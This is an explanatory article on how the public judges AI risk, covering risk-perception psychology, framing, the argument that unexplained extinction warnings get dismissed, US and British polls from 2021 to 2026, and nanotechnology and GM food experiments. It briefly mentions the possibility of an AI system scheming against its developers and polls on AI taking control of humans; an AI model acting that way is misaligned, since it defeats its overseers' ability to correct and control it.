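# How the public judges AI risk and responds to safety warnings

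## How risk judgements are formed and measured

Risk perception research is a branch of psychology that studies how people judge hazards and why their judgements often differ from those of engineers and statisticians. It developed in the 1970s around nuclear power and other industrial technologies. Researchers have since applied its methods to avian flu, genetically modified food, financial decisions and artificial intelligence (AI). The field's basic unit is the risk judgement, a person's view of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

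AI is an unusual case for research on risk judgement. Its risks include familiar harms such as job loss and discrimination, but some AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies also warn of an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. No accident record exists for such an event, and few members of the public have the training to check the argument for it, so most people have to judge the warning by other means.

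### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the procedure in *What makes risk acceptable?* and repeat it almost unchanged. Participants rate every item on nine seven-point scales. The scales cover whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can avert the harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

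Some of these ratings are correlated across hazards, so two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk, can summarise the nine scales. Dread risk covers harms that are catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening. Unknown risk covers harms that are new, delayed and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of risk* that regulators need to know how the public thinks about hazards, because well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

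Dread and unfamiliarity explain lay judgements of risk better than expected deaths (the number of people a hazard would kill multiplied by the chance that it does). In Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat study, run online in 2013, participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others against it. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The study recruited only 83 people, and some of them judged benefit instead of risk. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) found the same two dimensions in the average ratings of 382 participants, using a newer list of hazards, but individual answers fitted the pattern only modestly. Dread and unfamiliarity therefore help explain why the public as a whole fears one technology more than another, but they are a weaker guide to what any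 one person will think.

According to the review *High impact low probability events*, experts concentrate on estimates of fatalities, while laypeople also weigh controllability, possible catastrophe and threats to future generations. This difference does not make lay judgement irrational. A technology's name alone can bring these additional considerations to mind. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risk figures and did not know which technology it was.

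*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* argues that psychologists can ask the same questions about AI even if people do not regard it as a hazard. An AI catastrophe would seem to score high on both dimensions. Novelty is probably not the only reason for public unease. More Americans started using AI applications between 2024 and 2025, but *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found no improvement in their views of the field. Their strongest worry was unintended consequences.

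### Affect and availability

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it. People tend to think that the riskier something is, the less beneficial it is, although risk and benefit need not be inversely related in reality. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that time pressure strengthened the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, as one would expect if people rely on feeling when they cannot deliberate.

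A second experiment in that paper tested cause and effect, and Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated it in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a passage that described either the risk or the benefit as high or low, and rated both again. Passages about high risk lowered perceived benefit, and passages about high benefit lowered perceived risk. Passages about low benefit did not raise perceived risk, although the theory had predicted that they would. Efendic and colleagues also caution that the design does not show that feelings caused the changes, because a reader might simply reason that a very useful technology must have passed many safety checks. Estimates of the strength of the relation also differ.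 *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* puts the average correlation in the original work at −0.12, which would mean that one rating accounts for under 2% of the variation in the other, whereas Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey report a very strong inverse relation.

Applied to AI, the heuristic would lead someone who likes the chatbot that drafts their letters to conclude that AI is safe, though drafting letters well is not evidence of safety. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which people's overall view of AI followed its perceived usefulness more closely than fears of harm. This fits the heuristic but does not establish it, since usefulness is also a good reason to approve of something.

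Under the availability heuristic, people judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Newswise's *Research Alert* summarises an experiment with 143 people in which the examples they could recall were more strongly linked to their risk judgements than their feelings were. Recalling more examples also changed their feelings.

García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reports that one staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", a view she found relatively common. Someone who has only seen ChatGPT produce mediocre recipes has little to draw on when imagining a dangerous AI, unless they have seen one in a film.

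### Framing

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some features and leaves others out. Suppose two articles describe an AI system that reads medical scans. Both mention that it catches tumours early and sometimes errs, but one focuses on early detection and the other on the errors. The articles differ only in emphasis, so their readers have the same facts but weigh them differently. If one article also explained that engineers cannot trace why the system flags a particular scan, its readers would learn a new fact. If they then became more worried than the other readers, emphasis alone could not explain the difference.

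Real texts often mix the two, because a fact that one reader already knows is news to another. Survey questions also frame risks. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured the same kinds of risk in two formats. The researchers asked participants how concerned they were about 12 named risks, then asked how risky they found ten applications, such as public surveillance, without naming the underlying risk. They used both formats because earlier work had found that people judge concrete situations differently from abstract descriptions.

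### Likelihood, concern and salience

Even with the wording fixed, a survey can ask about different things. Some older theories of health behaviour divided perceived threat into beliefs about severity and susceptibility, and treated fear as separate from both. Others, according to *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, equated risk judgement with probability alone. For AI, it helps to separate three answers: likelihood, or how probable a person thinks a harm is; concern, or how worried she says she is; and salience, or how high she ranks the issue among the most important problems.

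Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 5%. She ticks "very concerned", the top answer, when asked how worried she is, and ranks AI tenth on a list of national problems, behind the cost of living, health care and seven others. These answers are consistent. A 5% chance is low, but it is still alarming when the outcome is everyone's death. Her ranking depends on the nine other problems as much as on AI, and several of those problems may already be costing her money.

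Suppose a survey respondent puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, chooses the top answer when asked how much it worries her, and ranks AI tenth among political issues. Three pollsters who each asked her one of these questions could report that she thinks extinction unlikely, that it worries her a great deal, and that she hardly cares about AI as a political issue. A warning could also affect her three answers differently. If it raised her estimate from 5% to 10%, the estimate would double, but her stated concern could not rise because it was already at the top of the scale, and AI might well stay in tenth place.

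### The claim about unexplained warnings

People who write about AI safety often explain public indifference by a failure of explanation. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. The danger is unfamiliar. Most listeners have no experience or concept into which it fits.
2. People judge the unfamiliar by the nearest story they know, and for AI that story is science fiction.
3. A bare warning states a danger, and perhaps who says so, without explaining how the danger would arise. It therefore gives the listener nothing to put in the story's place.
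4. So a bare warning sounds like fiction, and the listener dismisses it.

The proposed remedy is a mechanism explanation, a step-by-step account of how the danger would come about. García Martínez, for instance, starts with how developers make AI systems. They feed data to a neural network, which learns from patterns in the data, rather than writing the system's abilities line by line. Looking inside the network afterwards reveals little about how it works. She thinks this explanation is needed before it makes sense to raise the possibility that a system might scheme against its developers.

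Much of this reasoning goes back to *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay by one of the earliest writers on AI extinction risk. *Inferential Distance*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum associated with him, defines the term as the number of steps or concepts one person must share before another can follow the point. Yudkowsky argues that everyone in a prehistoric band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers had the same background knowledge, so a speaker rarely needed to explain more than one new idea. Anyone who asserted something without visible support was probably lying or foolish. He argues that modern people still have these expectations, so an expert goes back one step when the listener needs several, and the listener concludes that the expert is crazy.

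Yudkowsky's essay offers no data for its evolutionary explanation, and ordinary overconfidence about how easy a subject is to explain could produce the same behaviour. Its main example is a biologist defending evolution, and it does not discuss AI or science fiction. The listener in the essay doubts the speaker's sanity. To apply the essay to AI, later writers had to add the premise used in the argument above, that the listener recognises a science fiction plot.

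Experience in politics partly supports the argument. García Martínez writes that people respond to the plain statement that AI poses an extinction risk by asking "How so?" Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, according to the Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he said that fear was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. But García Martínez opened her own briefings without first explaining a mechanism. She showed lawmakers a 2023 statement on extinction risk and the names of the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had signed it. This got lawmakers to listen to her, although it was still a bare warning by the definition above.

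Slovic's work poses a further difficulty for the argument that unfamiliarity makes people disbelieve in AI risk, because in his field unfamiliarity goes with greater fear. Both could be true. Surveys about pesticides or nuclear power concern things that everyone accepts are real, and people may have to accept that a danger exists before its novelty can frighten them. However, it would seriously weaken the argument if people dreaded AI without anyone having explained it to them.

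It also resembles the deficit model, an older idea that specialists in science communication regard with suspicion. The model holds that the public disagrees with scientists because it lacks knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will close the gap. The standard objection is that more knowledge often fails to change minds, since people also go by their values and by whom they trust. For example, *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) attributes much of the difference between expert and public views of radiation to how far people trust those who manage a technology and what benefits they see for themselves. The same article accepts that education about radiation can shift attitudes, so the objection does not mean that explanation is useless.

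AI safety writers also differ from promoters of nuclear power in hoping that knowledge will alarm people rather than calm them. Their proposal is narrower because it concerns one missing piece of knowledge, how present systems could lead to catastrophe. A listener could understand every step of that explanation and still reject the conclusion because she distrusts the person giving it.

### Four meanings of dismissal

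"Dismissed" can describe several outcomes, and an explanation would not fix them all. Some people never see a warning, or forget it within the hour. Others understand it but do not believe it, so they give the risk a low likelihood. The argument about science fiction predicts this disbelief.

A person may also believe a warning but rank it low, like the woman who put AI tenth, or believe it and do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. The obstacles they name include people's reluctance to think about death and the lack of any link to their own lives. A clearer explanation of how the risk arises might not remove either obstacle.

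Outward signs of belief can also mislead. García Martínez observes that parliamentarians are polite and seldom tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she counts their actions instead. One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, but the beliefs of the other two thirds are unknown.

### What polls, survey experiments and before-and-after studies can establish

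A poll can show how common an opinion is at a given time. A nationally representative web survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but web panels have further errors that this figure leaves out. Averages can also mislead. If half the public were terrified and half indifferent, the mean would describe neither group. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticises research on AI attitudes for relying almost entirely on methods that cannot detect such groups. A single poll also cannot show why people hold their views or how a warning affected those views.

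Researchers use survey experiments to test whether a text changes people's answers, randomly assigning people to read different texts. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the texts. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich reports that concern about AI's present harms remained high after people read dramatic warnings about AI.

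A direct test of the claim about unexplained warnings would need three groups: one that reads nothing about the danger, one that reads a bare warning, and one that reads the same warning with an explanation of the mechanism. If the claim is right, the first two groups will give similar average estimates of the danger's likelihood, and the third will give clearly higher ones. Even this result would not be conclusive, because the explained version is longer, and its length or detail might raise the estimates rather than the mechanism. Respondents who are paid to read a text also cannot ignore it as they would at home, and most such experiments collect answers within minutes, before anyone has had time to forget or to act.

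In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after an event. This design suits lectures and news shocks, which researchers can rarely assign at random, and it shows how much each person's answers changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) matched the answers of 89 participants at a public event at Harvard University and found that their estimate of existential risk rose by six percentage points on average. Because there was no comparison group, that increase may also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime, including the participants' sense of which answer the organisers hoped to see. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also unlikely to resemble those who don't.

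## Polls on AI risk from 2021 to June 2026

Our World in Data notes that comparable data on public opinion about AI over several years are rare, because most surveys are run only once. Two American series are exceptions. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has asked about AI in daily life since 2021, and the polling company YouGov has asked about human extinction since April 2023. Along with several shorter series and single polls, they show what people believed before the warnings of summer 2026.

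### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who felt more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, and 52% in a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026.

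The jump was between 13 and 16 points in every age group, so its cause must have reached people of all ages. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022 and became famous over the following months. The first widely reported warnings also came in this period. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in some AI development, and soon afterwards scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction risk. Pew's yearly figures are too infrequent to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. Most of the net shift towards concern came from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36%. The share who felt more excited fell from 15% to 10%.

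The flat line after 2023 hides two opposite trends, which appear when Pew splits the "more concerned than excited" answers by age:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

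Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, largely cancelling out. Pew gives no reason for the fall. Familiarity may have calmed some people. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly in the last year. But adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and the youngest adults became more worried.

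Pew's question also cannot show whether people who were already concerned have become more worried. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

### More harm than good

Other pollsters ask whether AI does more harm than good, and on that question opinion did worsen in the year before summer 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the change seems to have come from people forming an opinion.

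Gallup and Bentley University released a similar result in July. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. The increase returned the share almost to its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30, however, the share was much higher in 2026 (47%) than in 2023 (30%).

The main reason Gallup's 39% is far below Quinnipiac's 55% seems to be that Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% of them did. Gallup also asks about society, while Quinnipiac asks about people's own daily lives.

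Fear for jobs probably explains some of the recent pessimism. In Quinnipiac's two polls, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup found that the share expecting job losses over ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and Pew found that the share expecting losses over twenty years rose from 64% to 71% in two years. But concern about extinction also rose between early 2025 and spring 2026, so these figures cannot show which fear did more to increase pessimism.

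### Concern about extinction

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). In November the figures were 18% and 25% (YouGov, 2023). A year later the total had dropped to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% at the end of June (YouGov, 2025). Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 18% of 1,099 adult citizens were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, *AI*, 2026). This total of 45% was close to the 46% recorded in April 2023.

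The later surveys have margins of error of about four points, so the difference between 43% and 45% could easily be chance. The drop from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance, and the recovery in spring 2025 is just about large enough to rule it out. Nobody has a good explanation for the dip. AI systems kept improving throughout 2024, so concern about extinction does not simply rise with their capabilities.

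Some people suspected that YouGov had primed respondents in the first poll by asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and then mentioning the open letter, with its "profound risks to society and humanity". For a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov removed the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause later. It also let people say first that AI could not possibly end the human race, and did not ask the one in ten who said so how concerned they were. The result was still almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

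The second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. Two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. AI ranked fifth, after a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Below it were an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine. Since a quarter of respondents said they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, some of the concern about AI is probably just as weakly held.

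Naming a specific cause seems to raise reported concern. Before the poll mentioned any specific threat, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. The term fits only loosely, because the poll asked about concern rather than probability. People who had not thought about nuclear war until the poll mentioned it may have become more worried.

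### How wording drives the results

Critics of YouGov's question object that "how concerned are you about the possibility" mixes likelihood with badness. Some respondents may report how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, while others may report only how terrible it would be. Someone in the second group could put the chance at one in a million and still answer "very concerned". The critics expected this ambiguity to raise the figure slightly.

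The second poll of April 2023 offers a partial check, because it had a separate question about likelihood. Of its respondents, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46% were concerned about it, so the ambiguity made little difference to the total for AI. The answers differed more for other threats. For example, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. The near match for AI could therefore be a coincidence. Some people may worry about AI while thinking the threat unlikely, and about as many may think it likely without worrying.

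A different question format produces a much lower number. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI were picked by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Many people who are worried about AI will have used their three choices on other causes.

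A third question format gives a much higher figure. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a survey of 1,770 adults, run by YouGov for Yahoo in October 2025, that asked how likely various statements about AI were. In it, 53% rated "AI will destroy humanity" somewhat or very likely. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The last two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both likely. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement comes up, probably inflated all of these figures.

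Between June and October 2025, YouGov asked Americans three questions about AI and extinction and got results of 43%, 16% and 53%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months, so finding out whether public fear is rising requires comparing answers to the same question over time.

Small changes in wording can matter less than changes in format. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about the six-month pause. The plain version got 57% support, a version that quoted the technology leaders' fears got 61%, and one that added the critics' reply got 60%. With about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the warning on its own had no clear effect on support. However, most respondents may have already heard about the letter, and the question measured support for a policy, not belief in the danger.

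### Britain

YouGov has asked the pick-three question in Britain for longer. In 2016, 5% of Britons named robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, and in February 2022, 7% did (YouGov, 2023). The share reached 17% in 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction risk, and no other cause on the list had gained since February 2022. Support for government contingency plans against AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

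The British figure rose after that statement, which suggests that people don't always dismiss a bare warning. But ChatGPT had also arrived between the two surveys and may have contributed to the rise. Although more Britons saw AI as a possible cause of extinction, the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

In a separate British survey, only 17% of people thought first of AI's potential to cause an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. In later YouGov interviews, 32% of British residents brought up misuse such as fraud, scams and deepfakes. These results are some evidence against the premise that the public's main picture of AI comes from science fiction. They are not decisive, because someone who thinks first of jobs may still think of a film when a pollster asks about extinction.

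### Who worries more

The effect of age depends on the question. In April 2023, 60% of American adults under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were also more concerned than older people about extinction from climate change, asteroids and aliens, though not from nuclear weapons, so their answer about AI partly reflects greater general pessimism about humanity's future. On AI in daily life, older people were more worried. In Pew's survey the same year, 61% of the older group were more concerned than excited, against 42% of the younger group. By June 2026 the gap had narrowed to 59% against 55%.

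People who use AI, or say they know a great deal about it, are more likely to worry that it will end humanity. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults. Yet regular users are more hopeful about AI's effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected a positive effect and 27% a negative one, while 47% of all Americans expected a negative effect.

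That combination is surprising because the affect heuristic predicts that people who like a technology will judge it safe. The figures come from different surveys, so the hopeful users and the frightened users may be different people, and frequent users are often young. Because use and fear are linked, YouGov's extinction figures may also be a little high. Its respondents volunteered for an online panel and probably use AI more than the average American.

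Women worry more than men about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. But in August 2025, nearly equal shares of women (17%) and men (16%) picked AI as a likely cause of extinction.

Party differences change direction depending on the question. Democrats are more negative about AI overall. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of them were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. In April 2026, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one. But Republicans were more worried than average that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026) reports that 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned about this, compared with 52% of all voters.

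YouGov's pick-three question shows a similar gap, with 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats choosing AI. The format may explain this gap, because 56% of Democrats used a pick on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, leaving those Democrats fewer picks for AI. The Fox question had no such limit, so it is better evidence that fear of losing control to AI is not a particularly Democratic concern.

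### Believing in extinction and ranking AI low

In the last large poll before the summer, the online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% both thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as an important issue.

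If "important" here means a place in the top two, voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top political issue. Subtracting 25 from 27 leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in the top two, or about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% of voters who ranked AI that high come from the 73% who did not call extinction likely, and they make up about 5% of that group. Because the published figures are rounded, the two rates are practically the same.

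It is too strong to say that these voters "don't care" about AI, because they could choose only two issues, and a voter who ranked AI third would look the same as one who ranked it last. Still, AI also placed low in a spring 2026 ranking that Gizmodo reported, at 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance than any other issue.

Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Answers about jobs follow the same pattern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

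Of the four meanings of dismissal, this poll fits the one in which people believe a warning but rank it low. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that people disbelieve unexplained warnings. The pollster did not explain to these voters how AI could cause extinction, yet more than a quarter called it likely. An explanation might persuade some of the other 73%, but it is unclear what it would add for the 25%, who already accept the conclusion.

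Defenders of the claim can reply that the 25% do not really believe it. People who know little about a subject still answer questions about it, and their answers often change easily and have no effect on how they vote. On this view, the low ranking is evidence of shallow belief, and explaining the mechanism would turn a passing "likely" into a conviction strong enough to compete with concern about the cost of living. The finding that a quarter of Americans are concerned about an alien invasion gives this reply some support. But YouGov's extinction figure held up when the questions were thoroughly reordered in 2023, which would be unlikely if the answers were noise. People can also hold a real belief without acting on it, especially if they think the danger is distant or see nothing they could do about it.

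Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger stops being theoretical. He compares AI with Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court decision that protected US abortion rights until the court overturned it in 2022. He says polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans wasn't clear until it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that voters wouldn't make AI a priority without a crisis.

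## First impressions of nanotechnology and genetically modified food

Some poll answers about AI and extinction may be shallow, but shallow opinions are not necessarily easy to change. People may drop them when they hear something new, or they may start defending them. Psychologists and political scientists gathered evidence on both possibilities by studying how people form opinions about two technologies they barely know, nanotechnology and genetically modified (GM) food. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, and GM food comes from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered.

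### Balanced information about nanotechnology

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 American adults. Among those given only a short definition of nanotechnology, 53% had heard nothing about it before the survey and 28% had heard just a little. Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about the technology mostly liked it, and some researchers inferred that everyone else would too once they learned more. The published version of the experiment, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls this the familiarity hypothesis.

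The researchers expected people to divide instead. Under their theory of cultural cognition, people fit their factual beliefs about a danger to their values, because they find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society. The researchers measured those values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist (in favour of free markets and private choice) to communitarian. The theory predicts that individualists will play down a technology's risks, because accepting them would justify restraints on business, and that egalitarians will readily accept the same risks, because they already blame industry for inequality.

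About 1,500 participants read only the definition. Another 350 or so also read two short paragraphs in random order. One listed benefits such as food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The other said that research on the risks was not conclusive, but that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether slightly or greatly so. This gave a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), with these averages:

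| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information hardly changed people's average view of nanotechnology. Without it, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians did not differ significantly. With it, hierarchical individualists moved towards seeing benefit and egalitarian communitarians towards seeing risk, by 0.16 points each. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

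The split was real but small, with the gap between those two groups changing by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even then, the divergence between hierarchical and egalitarian participants passed only the loosest threshold, a 10% chance of seeing a difference that large if there was no real effect. The four groups who read the information averaged fewer than 90 people each.

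The averages also fit the theory only in part. Hierarchical communitarians moved as far towards seeing risk as egalitarian communitarians did, although the theory predicts that hierarchical people will resist claims about technological risk. The split was therefore mostly between individualists and communitarians. Liberals and conservatives diverged significantly, but Republicans and Democrats did not.

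Diverging answers don't necessarily mean that people believed different facts. The question was whether benefits outweigh risks, so two readers could agree on how likely every harm was and still answer differently because one cared more about privacy and the other about cheap energy. Separate questions about the likelihood of each harm would have been a better test of whether values shape factual beliefs.

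Among the people who read only the definition, just 11% gave no view on whether nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, even though the researchers had told participants to skip any question they were unsure about. So most people who had heard little or nothing about the technology had an opinion within minutes. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier working paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, attributes such opinions largely to affect, a quick good or bad feeling. If people can answer questions about an unfamiliar technology this readily, it would be less surprising that a quarter of voters call AI extinction likely.

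The experiment also suggests that people who already know about a technology may favor it for reasons other than what they have learned. Among participants who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power and gay marriage, which reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused. Kahan and his colleagues conclude that some third influence makes people both less worried about risk and more curious about new technology. Individualism was one possible influence. They estimated that a white man with a PhD and strongly individualist values had a 63% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10% for an African American who was otherwise average.

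The same caution applies to polls in which regular users of AI are more hopeful about its effects on society. Using AI may make people more hopeful, or people who were already hopeful may be more likely to use it.

None of this tests the effect of explaining how a harm would happen. Participants read in the paragraph on risks that nanomaterials might be harmful if inhaled, but not what a particle would do inside a lung. In the terms used for AI, this was close to a bare warning, with a list of benefits beside it. Communitarians still became more concerned, which is slight evidence against the idea that people dismiss any danger nobody has explained. However, harm from breathing in dust is a more familiar idea than being killed by a computer system, so the result may not apply to AI.

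### Who delivers the argument

In the first experiment, the paragraphs had no named author, so readers could react only to the content. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues added advocates in a second experiment, described in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*. Participants divided less along cultural lines when the advocates had diverse outlooks. People can apparently use a speaker's values to judge whether an argument is meant for people like them.

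This suggests that the range of people who give a warning about AI may matter as well as their expertise. A list of Nobel laureates and company heads shows that the signatories know the subject, but it gives an individualist little evidence that people who share her dislike of regulation are worried too.

### Facts, frames and the reading of later facts

James Druckman and Toby Bolsen compared how facts and frames affect opinion in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, published in the Journal of Communication in 2011. They ran experiments on opinions about GM food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy technology. Facts had no greater influence on opinion than background factors such as people's values. Adding a fact to an argument also did little to make it more persuasive.

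Suppose one advertisement says that nanotubes will make energy cheaper, and another says the same but also cites a study of solar cells. If both make readers equally favourable to nanotechnology, then thinking about energy prices changed their opinions and the study had no further effect. A rival advertisement about health risks could make readers less favourable, also without citing a study.

Druckman and Bolsen also followed opinions over time. Once people had formed a clear opinion, it shaped how they judged new facts, an effect psychologists call motivated reasoning. If a safety trial of nanotubes is inconclusive, a supporter may take the result as reassurance and an opponent may take it as a sign that something is wrong, leaving both more confident. Some of this can be sensible, since people with good grounds for a belief should ask more of evidence against it, but it is harder to justify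 when the first opinion came from a single argument in a survey.

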